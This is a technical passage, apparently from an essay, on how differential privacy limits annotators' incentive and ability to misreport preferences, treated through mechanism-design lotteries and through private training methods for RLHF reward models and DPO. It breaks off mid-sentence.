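The software seller can fix this by refusing to sell to anyone whose reported value is below the price, a remedy Pai and Roth describe for digital goods. Let $p$ be the probability that the price is 1 when a buyer who values the program at 1.2 reports honestly. If this buyer reports 0.7 instead, they lose a surplus of 0.2 whenever the price is 1, for an expected loss of about 0.2$p$. At ε = 0.1, the lie shifts at most 0.049$p$ of probability to the lower price, where the surplus is 0.7, so the expected gain is at most 0.034$p$. Honesty is now the best strategy, whatever the other buyers report.

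Binding people to their reports would not be enough without the limit on influence. Nissim and colleagues show this with $n$ buyers who each value a good at either 1/$n$ or a little over 1. The seller charges 1 if anyone reports the high value and 1/$n$ otherwise. If everyone else reports 1/$n$, a buyer who truthfully reports a high value raises the price from 1/$n$ to 1. Buyers with high values therefore do best to keep reporting 1/$n$, and the seller earns only 1/$n$ per buyer even when all of them would have paid 1.

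In the software example, the price that exposes a lie is also the price that the liar hopes to avoid. In other problems, the outcome that would expose a lie might almost never occur, so Nissim and colleagues make it occur sometimes. In one of their examples, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each participant attends their favourite of the two. Someone who values programme A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1 may report B as the worst, to help A survive. To discourage this, the government occasionally funds a random pair and assigns people by their reported rankings. If it draws B and C, the liar has to attend C, when an honest report would have placed them in B.

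The general procedure is a lottery between two rules:

1. With probability 1 − $q$, run the exponential mechanism on the reports and let people respond to the outcome as they like.
2. With probability $q$, ignore the reports and draw an outcome at random from a fixed list. Then require each person to respond in the way that would be best for someone with the preferences they reported.

The list must contain, for every possible lie, at least one outcome where the binding response hurts the liar. Let γ be the smallest such loss, taking for each lie the outcome that hurts most, and let $\tilde p$ be the smallest probability that the draw gives to any outcome on the list. Under the binding rule a lie never helps, and it costs at least $\tilde p\gamma$ on average. Under the exponential mechanism it gains less than 2ε, the rounded cap that the paper uses. Honesty is therefore strictly best whenever

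$$q\,\tilde p\,\gamma\;\ge\;2\varepsilon.$$

This makes the combined procedure exactly strategyproof, without payments, for people whose preferences don't depend on what others know. It also works for almost any goal that no single report can affect much. The usual alternatives are narrower. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when people may rank three or more outcomes in any order, every deterministic strategyproof rule that can select each outcome is a dictatorship.

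### What the lottery costs

Suppose there are 8 outcomes, the binding rule draws each with probability 1/8, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. Lying then lowers expected utility by at least 0.0125 under the binding rule, so $q$ must be at least 0.16. Roth (2014), in *Privacy as a Tool for Mechanism Design*, notes that lying can only help with probability 1 − $q$ and caps the gain at ε, which lowers the minimum $q$ to 0.074. The total variation cap from the previous section lowers it to about 0.04.

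Choosing at random 16% of the time may do less harm than it seems. In the earlier example with 8 policies, the leader had 620 approvals and the average policy had 472.5, so the random draws would lower the chosen policy's approvals by about 24 on average. The small ε does more harm, because with 1,000 annotators and ε = 0.001, the exponential mechanism would choose the leader 13.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a uniformly random draw.

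If the goal is to maximise average utility, Nissim and colleagues bound the exponential mechanism's expected loss by

$$\frac{4}{n\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{n\varepsilon|S|}{2}\Big),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of outcomes. With 8 outcomes and ε = 0.001, bringing this down to 0.1 takes about 281,000 annotators, and the random draws can add up to 0.16. The total variation cap helps here too. With $q$ still at 0.16, it allows ε to rise to 0.0048, and the number of annotators falls to about 59,000.

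A larger ε makes the exponential mechanism more accurate but requires a larger $q$ to keep people reporting honestly. When the designer balances the two, the total loss shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many people. With $\tilde p\gamma$ = 0.0125, the paper's formula guarantees a loss of at most 0.18 for a million annotators. For the 1,000 annotators in the running example, the formula gives a $q$ above 1, which is impossible.

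A well-chosen list of plans reduces this loss. Roth describes a city that builds schools according to reported addresses and lets each family use only the school nearest to the address it gave. With many schools and many possible sites, there are so many plans that a uniform draw from all of them would give each a tiny probability. But a lie about an address will send the family to the farther school under some plan that puts one school at a site and all the others at the next site along. The city can draw uniformly from just the $m$ plans of this kind, so $\tilde p$ is 1/$m$ however many schools it builds.

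### Rules that are honest for every draw of the noise

The lottery makes honesty best on average, while a noisy vote between two options makes it best for every random draw. In *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011), the organiser draws a random number $r$ from a two-sided distribution whose width is proportional to 1/ε, and option A wins if its lead over B is at least $r$. If $r$ is 12, A needs a lead of 12 votes, and a vote for A can only help it get there. The same reasoning works for any other draw, so a voter who learned $r$ in advance would still vote honestly.

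Since honesty here comes from the structure of the vote, ε doesn't have to be tiny. Chen and colleagues show that the expected number of people who get their preferred option is within 1/ε of the maximum. At ε = 0.1, the expected shortfall is fewer than 10 people, whether 1,000 or a million vote.

Chen and colleagues drew on a more general method for making strategyproof rules private, which Xiao had circulated earlier in 2011. In the street example, the planner counts the residents who report each location, adds noise to the counts, raises them all by a constant so that none is negative, and places the facility at the median. The noise acts like imaginary residents. It doesn't give real residents a reason to lie, because a strategyproof rule gives nobody a reason to lie whatever the others report.

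This repair needs a strategyproof rule to start from and a short list of possible reports. Its error grows at least in proportion to the length of that list. A person who answers 100 comparisons can submit $2^{100}$ different sets of answers, and noise in that many counts would overwhelm the reports of 1,000 real annotators. The method suits a vote between two finished policies much better than it suits training a reward model.

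### When people also value privacy

An outcome may reveal something about the people who influenced it. If every report leads to nearly the same outcome, someone who wants privacy may choose the report that reveals the least about them. Xiao therefore asks whether people might still answer dishonestly under a rule that is both private and strategyproof.

Publishing extra information can give people a reason to misreport even when the rule itself is strategyproof. Suppose the planner uses the noisy median to place a hospital and then publishes the noisy counts as well. The rule remains strategyproof if residents don't care about privacy. But the published counts reveal information about each resident, and Xiao assumes that the resulting harm is at least proportional to ε, however large the town is. If everyone else lives at one end of the street, the chance that one resident's report moves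 the hospital falls exponentially with the number of residents. In a large town, anyone who cares even a little about privacy therefore does better by always giving the same address, wherever they live. A developer who published a noisy summary of annotators' preferences alongside the model could create a similar incentive.

A smaller ε doesn't necessarily help, because it also shrinks the benefit of honesty. If the harm from lost privacy is proportional to ε, and an honest report can improve the outcome by at most about ε/2, the ratio of harm to benefit may stay the same.

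Chen and colleagues avoid this by measuring privacy loss separately for each outcome. They assume that an outcome causes a person little privacy loss if it would have been about as likely whatever that person had reported. In the two-option vote, an honest ballot either elects the voter's favourite or leaves the winner unchanged, in which case observers have the same evidence as if the voter had lied. Honesty is therefore best for anyone who values that victory at more than twice the largest privacy loss from either result. This holds even in a lopsided vote, where one ballot almost never changes the winner, because the ballot's expected effect on privacy is equally small.

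Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a loss of privacy. Xiao assumes that a person whose report is unrelated to the truth reveals nothing, so the loss depends on that person's strategy. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2014) criticises an early version of this idea with an example in which Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and he is equally likely to prefer either. By this measure, Bob reveals one bit of information if he answers honestly and nothing if he tosses a coin. But Alice hears "rye" half the time in both cases and can't tell which strategy he used, so it is hard to see why Bob should feel exposed only when he is honest. The abstract of *Privacy Games* reports that people who value privacy may nonetheless prefer to randomise, even in very simple games where others would give a straight answer.

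Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky themselves assume only an upper limit on each person's privacy cost, and they adapt the binding lottery so that the penalty for lying exceeds it. This requires a very large population. Nissim and Xiao work through a case in which a seller sets a price in whole cents up to 1 and picks it at random with probability η. Under the random price, a lie costs a buyer at least 0.00005 on average. A buyer whose privacy cost is at most $c$ε will be honest if

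$$2\varepsilon+c\,\varepsilon<0.00005\,\eta.$$

With η = 0.1 and $c$ = 3, ε must be below one in a million. The exponential mechanism's accuracy bound is then about 15 million at 95% confidence, equal to the seller's revenue from 15 million sales at the highest price. Some people may also value privacy too much for any feasible penalty to keep them honest, so the paper's goal is honesty from almost everyone else.

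### What could bind an annotator

Once a developer releases a single policy to everybody, annotators have no further choice that the developer could restrict. To bind annotators to their answers, the developer would have to make some consequence for each annotator depend on what that annotator reported. Chen and colleagues describe a poll on which of two magazines is more popular, in which each respondent receives a copy of the magazine they voted for.

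The equivalent for annotators might be a personal assistant fitted to their answers, though this is my illustration rather than a published proposal. For each annotator, the developer could draw two of the 8 candidate policies at random and give that person a free subscription to whichever one their answers favour. An annotator who answered falsely would then risk getting a worse assistant. The exponential mechanism would still choose the policy for the public, so the developer would never need to release a random one.

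The incentive to report truthfully could be weak. If only one of the 28 possible pairs exposes a particular lie, and the annotator loses 0.1 when it does, the average loss from lying is 0.0036. To keep the possible gain below that, ε would have to be about 0.007. The accuracy bound would then be about 1,420 votes, which is more than the 1,000 annotators in the running example could cast, but only 7% of 20,000 votes.

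Some lies would also go unpunished. Ada, who cares only about detail, pretended to dislike caution. If the developer fitted an assistant to her false report and offered a pair resembling her two original responses, she would still get the more detailed one. Her lie would hurt her only if the more detailed assistant were also much more cautious, because the developer would then assign her the less detailed one based on her answers.

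Exaggeration is harder to catch. Someone who claims to hold every preference ten times as strongly as they do still ranks all the policies in the same order, so offering them a choice between any two assistants would not reveal the lie. In the formula, γ would be zero, so no value of $q$ would be large enough. The developer would have to make people give up something, such as a faster response, to get the assistant they claim to prefer strongly.

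A personal assistant also reveals something about the person who receives it. Xiao raises the same problem with the original lottery, whose binding responses can disclose people's reports even though the exponential mechanism is private. And a contractor who never uses the assistant would lose nothing by lying.

### Effort and the cost of lying

Careful judgement takes time, and the cap limits what an annotator can get in return. Suppose an annotator would pay $200 to have the best candidate policy released rather than the worst. At ε = 0.1, replacing random clicks with careful answers is worth at most $10 to them. If 100 comparisons take two minutes each, that is no more than $3 an hour, and usually much less. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators want to influence the final policy. An annotator with no other motive would probably not read the responses.

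This problem also exists without differential privacy. In a majority vote among 1,000 people, one vote decides the result only about 2.5% of the time when everyone else tosses a coin, and far less often when one side is clearly ahead. Nissim and colleagues point out that economists have long used the same lack of influence to explain free-riding, where people leave others to pay for something that everyone shares. The cap extends the problem to every annotator, including any who would otherwise have had a decisive vote and a good reason to think hard about it.

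Careless answers may not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute much of the inconsistency to people with no settled opinion. Such people would need to think harder than most to give a meaningful answer.

The best reply to the original objection is that people have reasons to be honest besides the outcome. If lying feels bad enough to outweigh a gain of 0.05, an annotator will tell the truth at ε = 0.1, whatever anyone else does. For the annotator with $200 at stake, a reluctance to lie worth just over $10 is enough. A reluctance worth 60 cents would be enough to prevent the lie in the earlier approval vote, which gained 0.003. Pai and Roth make a similar point about participating at all, suggesting that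 the joy of furthering science, or even a love of filling out forms, could be incentive enough.

This reply requires much less of the developer than a binding lottery does, and it is plausible for many annotators, but it depends on their other motives. In the software example, a buyer who sees nothing wrong with haggling will understate their value for a tiny gain, and 1,000 such buyers will halve the seller's revenue. Someone who speaks for a neglected group may feel a duty to exaggerate on its behalf. A dislike of lying also does little to encourage effort, since a person who clicks through 100 comparisons without reading them may not think of it as lying.

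## Limiting a whole annotator when training the reward model

The caps in the previous sections apply to everything one annotator submits, but most private training methods protect only individual comparisons. If training is 0.1-private for a single comparison, an annotator in the running example who falsifies all 100 has as much influence as a coalition of 100 people who each falsify one. The guarantee for that annotator is therefore only ε = 10, which caps their gain at 0.9999 and so barely limits it.

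A noisy count can allow nearly this much. Suppose 50,050 of the 100,000 comparisons favour style A, and the developer adds just enough Laplace noise to protect one comparison at ε = 0.1. If an annotator who chose A every time switches to B every time, A's count falls to 49,950 and its chance of winning drops from 99.7% to 0.3%.

The slack δ grows even faster. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use a standard conversion for a person who contributes at most $k$ records. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for that person it is private with parameters

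$$\Big(k\varepsilon,\;\; \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\Big).$$

With $k$ = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the new δ is about 2.1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

People also contribute unequal amounts. In a collection of Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender contributed 2 records and the most prolific contributed 5,049. When a guarantee covers single records, anyone can gain more influence by supplying more records.

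### What an annotator can falsify

Label privacy protects the stated preference and treats the prompt and both responses as fixed and public. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) uses it because developers typically draw prompts from existing collections. A contractor who receives a fixed list of prompts and responses can falsify only the labels, so label privacy is enough to limit that contractor's influence if it covers all 100 labels together.

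Chatbot users may be able to manipulate more. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes learning from the preferences of a system's own users. A user who writes the prompts also decides which subjects the reward model learns about, and could ask 100 questions about a single product. Label privacy doesn't limit this, because its guarantee doesn't cover changes to the prompts. The developer needs privacy for the full record, which includes the prompt, the responses and the preference. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, choose this unit to protect confidentiality, and give the example of a user whose prompt describes having early-onset Parkinson's disease.

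Contractors can also influence prompts if the developer chooses each new prompt based on earlier answers. A false answer may then change which prompts they see next.

Annotator-level privacy can cover either labels or full records. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all the labels from one person, while Chua and colleagues protect all of one person's text. Chua and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one contains a person's data and the other omits it. A liar replaces their data, which amounts to one removal and one addition, so an ε guarantee under this definition gives only a 2ε guarantee against a liar.

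### Flipping labels at random

Randomised response keeps each label with probability $s=\sigma(\varepsilon)=e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and otherwise flips it. At ε = 0.1, it keeps 52.5% of labels. Changing the true label swaps the probabilities of the two possible results, whose ratio is $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the method is ε-private for that label. Training on the randomised labels is post-processing, so it preserves this guarantee.

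Ordinary regression on flipped labels makes preferences look much weaker than they are. Suppose annotators choose one response over another 80% of the time, a lead of 1.39 points. After flipping at ε = 0.1, that response wins only 51.5% of comparisons, and the estimated lead drops to 0.06.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let $\ell(y)$ be the ordinary loss for label $y$, which is 0 or 1, and let $\tilde y$ be the label after the random flip. The corrected loss is

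$$\hat\ell(\tilde y)=s\,\ell(\tilde y)-(1-s)\,\ell(1-\tilde y).$$

If the true label is $y$, the average over the random flip is

$$s\big[s\,\ell(y)-(1-s)\,\ell(1-y)\big]+(1-s)\big[s\,\ell(1-y)-(1-s)\,\ell(y)\big]=(2s-1)\,\ell(y).$$

The terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the ordinary loss times a constant, so with enough data the regression recovers the lead of 1.39. The constant $2s-1$ equals $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is also the cap on an annotator's gain. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.05.

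To limit annotators' incentive to cheat, the developer should collect the true labels and do the flipping itself. To correct for the flips, the developer has to magnify the remaining signal, by a factor of 20 at ε = 0.1. If annotators' own devices do the flipping, an annotator can disable it and still have their label magnified. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that a manipulator's influence on an average grows in proportion to 1/ε in such systems, and that no protocol in which each person sends a single randomised message can avoid this. A smaller ε would therefore make cheating more rewarding in these systems.

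A developer who holds the true labels can also use less noise. Chowdhury and colleagues add a random linear term, $w^\top\theta$, and a penalty on large weights to the total loss. This method draws noise once for the whole dataset instead of once for each label. The basic version protects a single label, and its proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues analyse randomised response at ε/$m$ for each label, which covers all $m$ labels from one annotator. With $m$ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the developer leaves each label unchanged with probability 50.025%. Their error bound grows with $m$, so under this method the developer would do better to use one comparison from each annotator and discard the other 99.

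Dividing ε by $m$ is stricter than the incentive cap requires. Each label gets a separate random flip, so Kairouz and colleagues' composition formula gives the exact total variation distance when an annotator reverses all 100 labels.

| ε for each label | Chance of keeping a label | ε for all 100 labels | Cap implied by that ε | Exact cap on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.38 |
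| 0.0125 | 50.3% | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 50.025% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

A developer who only wants to keep one annotator's gain below 0.05 can therefore use ε = 0.0125 for each label instead of 0.001, but this gives up the stronger guarantee of 0.1-privacy. The larger ε also works only if each label is randomized separately, which is not the case for the noisy count at the start of this section.

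### Clipping each annotator's gradient

The more common approach leaves the labels alone and adds noise during training. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a gradient, a vector that describes how the loss changes with each weight. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, limits each contribution to the gradient and adds noise. The version that Chua and colleagues use for whole people repeats these steps:

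1. Draw a random batch of annotators.
2. For each annotator in the batch, average the gradients from a sample of their comparisons.
3. If an annotator's average is longer than a fixed length $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Average the results over the batch and add Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$.
5. Use the noisy average to update the weights.

Suppose $C = 1$ and all 1,000 annotators take part in a step. Replacing one person's data then moves the average by at most 0.002, regardless of which responses they chose or how many comparisons they gave. If the developer clipped each comparison separately, one annotator could contribute 100 clipped gradients. Chua and colleagues also test that approach, keeping at most $k$ records per person and setting the noise for groups of $k$, using a tighter conversion than the general formula.

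Clipping can also limit the effect of exaggeration. Suppose every pair of responses differs by the same feature vector $v$, and consider the first step of training, when all weights are zero. An annotator who chooses the preferred response 60% of the time contributes an average gradient of length $0.1\|v\|$. One who exaggerates by choosing it 98% of the time contributes $0.48\|v\|$. If $C=0.1\|v\|$, both contributions have the same length after clipping, so exaggeration has no effect on that step.

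Each training step reuses the annotators' answers, so the developer has to track the total privacy loss. Random batches reduce this loss because an annotator outside the batch has no influence on that step. If each annotator has a 5% chance of entering a batch and a step is 0.1-private for those in the batch, the step is about 0.005-private overall. Adding the losses from 1,000 such steps gives ε = 5.2, while the formula for long sequences gives about 0.8 with δ = 0.00001. Gaussian noise requires a slightly different calculation, so developers use software to convert a target ε and δ into a noise level.

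To get this saving, the developer should randomly sample annotators rather than comparisons. A random batch of 500 comparisons contains only 0.5% of the data in the running example, but it has a 39% chance of including at least one answer from any given annotator.

### Removing outliers with AUP-RLHF

Clipping at a fixed length requires the same noise however closely annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, AUP-RLHF, uses less noise when they agree. If everyone's comparisons come from the same distribution, averaging each annotator's gradient over $m$ comparisons should bring the averages within a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ of one another. The algorithm sets a radius ρ of about this size.

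At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of annotators and averages each annotator's gradients. For each average gradient, it counts how many of the batch's average gradients lie within ρ of it. It then adds noise to both the mean of these counts and a threshold of four fifths of the batch size, and halts training if the noisy mean is below the noisy threshold.

Otherwise the algorithm removes outliers, using a wider radius of 2ρ. It drops any annotator with less than half of the batch within that radius and keeps any with at least two thirds. Between these limits, the chance of keeping an annotator rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a batch of 50, an annotator with 30 gradients within the radius has a 60% chance of staying. The algorithm then averages the remaining gradients and adds noise proportional to ρ instead of $C$.

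The gradual cut-off prevents one person from excluding many others. A false report can change everyone else's count by 1, which might push a whole group below a sharp cut-off. With the gradual cut-off and a batch of 50, a false report changes each other person's chance of staying by at most 12 percentage points.

The halting test is a serious problem when annotators disagree. Suppose a batch of 50 splits into camps of 44 and 6 whose gradients are more than ρ apart. The average count is 39.4, just below the threshold of 40, so the test fails before noise is added. Any minority camp above about 11% has this effect. Chua and colleagues tested the method that AUP-RLHF builds on and concluded that its assumption of independent records from a single distribution could be too restrictive for real data.

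Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments at ε = 3 and ε = 8, where one annotator's gain could still reach 0.91 and 0.999, respectively. At ε = 0.1, the noise in the halting test would typically be larger than their batches of 50 annotators, so a useful incentive guarantee would need much larger batches. Their privacy theorem also appears to contain a misprint, since its formula gives more noise as ε rises, while their measured noise falls from 0.586 at ε = 1 to 0.102 at ε = 8 when each person gives 10 comparisons.

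### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun add noise only while learning the reward model. They then derive the policy from the private reward $\tilde r$. When there are few possible responses, they can compute the best policy exactly:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

For long texts this is infeasible, so they sample $N$ responses from the starting model and return the one with the highest reward. Neither method uses the comparisons again, so the guarantee also covers the policy, by post-processing. This holds even when τ is small and small differences in reward change the policy sharply.

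It is also convenient to add the noise when training the reward model. If every feature vector has length at most $L$, the gradient from one comparison under a linear reward has length at most $2L$, so the developer can set the clipping threshold to $C=2L$ and clipping will change nothing. Policy gradients have no such limit, because they involve dividing by the probability of a response, which can be close to zero.

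Cho and Sun protect one record. To protect a whole annotator, the developer could average that annotator's gradients before adding noise. The same clipping length would work, because an average of vectors no longer than $2L$ is also no longer than $2L$. But the noise would have to mask the influence of one of 1,000 annotators instead of one of 100,000 records. If everyone took part in every step, the noise in the average gradient would be 100 times as large for the same ε. The policy stage would stay the same, but Cho and Sun's accuracy analysis would have to change because it treats every record as an independent draw, and 100 answers from one person reflect the same tastes.

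When privacy covers prompts as well as labels, the policy stage must not use the participants' prompts. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) use public prompts instead. They generate new responses to these prompts and label the responses with private reward models. Developers can reuse the resulting synthetic dataset in any later training.

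Gao and Yang also protect one record at a time. They sort comparisons into clusters and train a separate reward model on each, and their privacy guarantee relies on each record belonging to only one cluster. An annotator's 100 comparisons could fall into several clusters, so to protect whole annotators, a developer would have to add up the privacy losses from those clusters or assign each annotator to just one.

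### Private DPO and noise at every stage

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so the policy itself has to be trained privately. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats DPO and reward-based training as sequences of losses and minimises each one with a private optimiser. DP-SGD requires the developer to clip the policy gradients, which are unbounded, and Cho and Sun object that clipping can distort training.

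Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect single preferences with a more targeted kind of noise. In DPO, the gradient from one comparison is a number ψ between 0 and 1 times a vector that does not depend on the stated preference. Reversing the preference replaces ψ with ψ − 1. Their method, PrivDPO, replaces ψ with a random number:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.\end{cases}$$

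The average of $\tilde\psi$ is ψ. Reversing the preference swaps the probabilities of the two values, so a single preference has ε-label privacy. If ε = 0.1 and ψ = 0.5, then $\tilde\psi$ is about +10 with probability 52.5% and −10 with probability 47.5%.

The corrected loss removes the bias that Jiang and colleagues argue label flipping introduces into DPO. Applying it to DPO and dividing by $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ gives exactly the two values above, with the same probabilities. The methods differ when training makes repeated passes through the data. A developer can flip each label once, store the result and train on it many times with no further privacy loss. PrivDPO draws fresh noise on each pass, so each additional pass adds another ε, and Jiang and colleagues make only one pass. Under either method, an annotator with 100 comparisons has a guarantee of only 100ε.

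Zhang and colleagues describe another design, by Fan Wu and others, that adds noise at every stage of RLHF by using DP-SGD for the initial fine-tuning, the reward model and the policy. If the same comparisons enter both reward and policy training, the developer has to divide ε between the two stages, for example 0.05 for each. Alternatively, the developer can use half of the annotators in one stage and half in the other. The split has to be by person, because dividing each person's comparisons would leave everyone in both stages. Noise at every stage is necessary only if each stage uses data from participants, such as model answers written by the same annotators.

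### Who counts as one annotator

A person with five accounts has as much influence as a coalition of five people. At ε = 0.1 for each account, the cap on that person's gain rises from 0.05 to 0.24, and δ grows about sixfold. Averaging each account's gradients strengthens the incentive to open more accounts, because extra comparisons under one account give no extra influence.

The developer doesn't need to detect every duplicate account to make buying influence this way unprofitable. Each additional account raises the cap by at most 0.05, which is worth $10 to the earlier annotator with $200 at stake, so an identity check that costs more than $10 to evade would remove the gain from influence. Annotators who earn wages through each account may still find duplicates worthwhile, and they would then get the extra influence at no additional cost.

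If the developer finds accounts that appear to belong to one person, it can pool their comparisons and clip them as one annotator. Pooling two people by mistake does not break the guarantee, but they then share one person's influence. The developer should look for links in payment details or identity documents rather than in the answers, because a dishonest annotator could imitate someone else's answers to get their accounts pooled and reduce that person's influence.

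Sometimes the data doesn't identify people. Chua and colleagues had no author names for one dataset of book summaries, so they protected each book instead. An author with several books would have a weaker guarantee. So would an annotator with several work sessions if a developer recorded the sessions but not who completed them.

A company may also tell the annotators it employs which answers to prefer. If it employs 50, ε = 0.1 for each annotator becomes ε = 5 for the company, with a cap of 0.99. The developer could treat the company as a single annotator by averaging all its workers' gradients before clipping. With only five such companies, though, the noise would have to hide a fifth of the data, and little could be learned from the rest. Limiting how many annotators come from one employer is more practical. The developer's guidelines also shape everyone's answers, and differential privacy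 does not limit that influence.

Even without an employer, annotators who can see or discuss each other's work may influence one another. If one person's false answers change what others submit, the guarantee for a group applies instead of the one for an individual.

### Tuning on the raw comparisons

A developer who tunes a reward model may try 20 combinations of clipping length, learning rate and number of steps, then keep the model that best predicts held-out comparisons. If each run is 0.1-private and uses the same training annotators, the cap on each annotator's gain rises from 0.05 to 0.17, even by the exact composition formula. There is no cap for the annotators who supplied the held-out comparisons unless the developer makes the final choice privately.

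The exponential mechanism could make this choice. Suppose each reward model's score is the sum, over 200 held-out annotators, of the share of each annotator's comparisons that it predicts correctly. With 20 models and ε = 0.1, the accuracy bound allows the chosen model to score 120 points below the best, out of a possible 200, so the choice could be very poor. Tuning on public data avoids the problem. Some settings need no tuning. For example, Cho and Sun calculate the clipping length in their simulations from the maximum size of the features.

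Removing careless annotators raises the same difficulty. *Users as Annotators* estimates how attentive each user is from their history of preferences. If a developer estimates attentiveness by comparing users with one another, one person's false answers can change how much weight other people's answers receive, and clipping that person's gradient does not limit this effect. Hidden questions with known answers are safer because the developer can judge each annotator without using anyone else's responses.

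## The randomness that trained policies already have

The methods in the previous section add noise to the labels or to training, but chatbots usually already sample their responses at random. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, prove that this randomness makes a single response differentially private if the policy is optimal under a KL penalty. The privacy guarantee weakens as the chatbot gives more responses. The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying need not weaken, because many annotators care about the average response.

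### The best policy as an exponential mechanism

The previous section gave the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\tau}.$$

To prove this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{Z\,\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}=\tau\ln Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

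The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π = π*, so every other policy scores lower.

If the starting policy gives all responses the same probability, π* is the exponential mechanism with the reward as its score and 1/τ in place of ε/(2Δ). Any other starting policy gives some responses more weight before the reward is applied, which the general definition of the mechanism allows. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, point out that physicists call this formula the Gibbs distribution, where temperature corresponds to τ. The policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as τ approaches zero, and it approaches the starting policy as τ grows.

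Let Δr be the most that a change in one participant's data can change the reward of any response. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that one response drawn from π* is then (2Δr/τ)-private. For neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$,

$$\frac{\pi^*_{D}(y)}{\pi^*_{D'}(y)}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_D(y)-r_{D'}(y)}{\tau}\Big)\cdot\frac{Z_{D'}}{Z_D}\;\le\;e^{\Delta r/\tau}\cdot e^{\Delta r/\tau}=e^{2\Delta r/\tau}.$$

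The starting probability of $y$ cancels, and the rest of the argument is the same as for the exponential mechanism. The proof assumes that the starting policy doesn't depend on the annotators' data. If the same people also wrote answers for the initial fine-tuning, the lemma doesn't cover their influence through those answers.

Huang and Kannan note that a more random outcome is not always more private. A chatbot that tossed a coin to choose between one annotator's two favourite responses would still reveal that annotator's tastes. The KL penalty helps privacy because it makes the response probabilities change gradually with the reward.

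### How far one annotator can move the reward

The lemma is useful only if Δr is small. The simplest case in the paper has a fixed list of options, each scored by its average rating. If 10,000 people have rated an option from 0 to 1, changing one rating moves its average by at most 0.0001. At τ = 0.1, that changes the option's weight by at most about 0.1%. If only ten people have rated it, one rating can move the average by 0.1 and multiply the weight by 2.7. Options with few ratings are therefore the easiest to manipulate.

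A reward model shares information between responses, so it needs enough data about every combination of features. For a linear reward, Zhang, Shi and colleagues state that one response has $\varepsilon_0$-label privacy with

$$\varepsilon_0=\big(2+2e^{2B}\big)\,\frac{k_1 d}{N\tau}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $d$ the number of features. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and $B$ is the greatest length that the weight vector θ may have. Two responses can then differ by at most $2B$ points. The constant $k_1$ measures coverage. For every direction $v$ of length 1 in feature space, the comparisons must satisfy

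$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(v^\top[\phi(x_j,y_j^{+})-\phi(x_j,y_j^{-})]\big)^2\;\ge\;\frac{N}{k_1 d}.$$

This means annotators must have compared responses that differ enough in every direction. A false label cannot reduce this coverage, because changing a label can only reverse the sign of a difference.

The running example has $d$ = 10 and $N$ = 100,000. With $B$ = 1, $k_1$ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives ε of about 0.017 for one comparison. For an annotator who falsifies all 100 labels, ε is 100 times as large, about 1.7, which caps the gain from lying near 0.69. Adding annotators would lower this cap, but asking each one for more comparisons would not, because ε for one comparison would fall in proportion to the increase in labels each annotator could falsify.

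The published constant appears to be too small. The last steps of the proof leave out the 2 from the lemma, and they treat the difference between two feature vectors as having length at most 1, although it can reach 2. A direct calculation avoids both problems. Flipping one label changes the gradient of the log-likelihood by exactly the feature difference, so by at most 2 in length. The curvature of the log-likelihood, which resists this push, is at least

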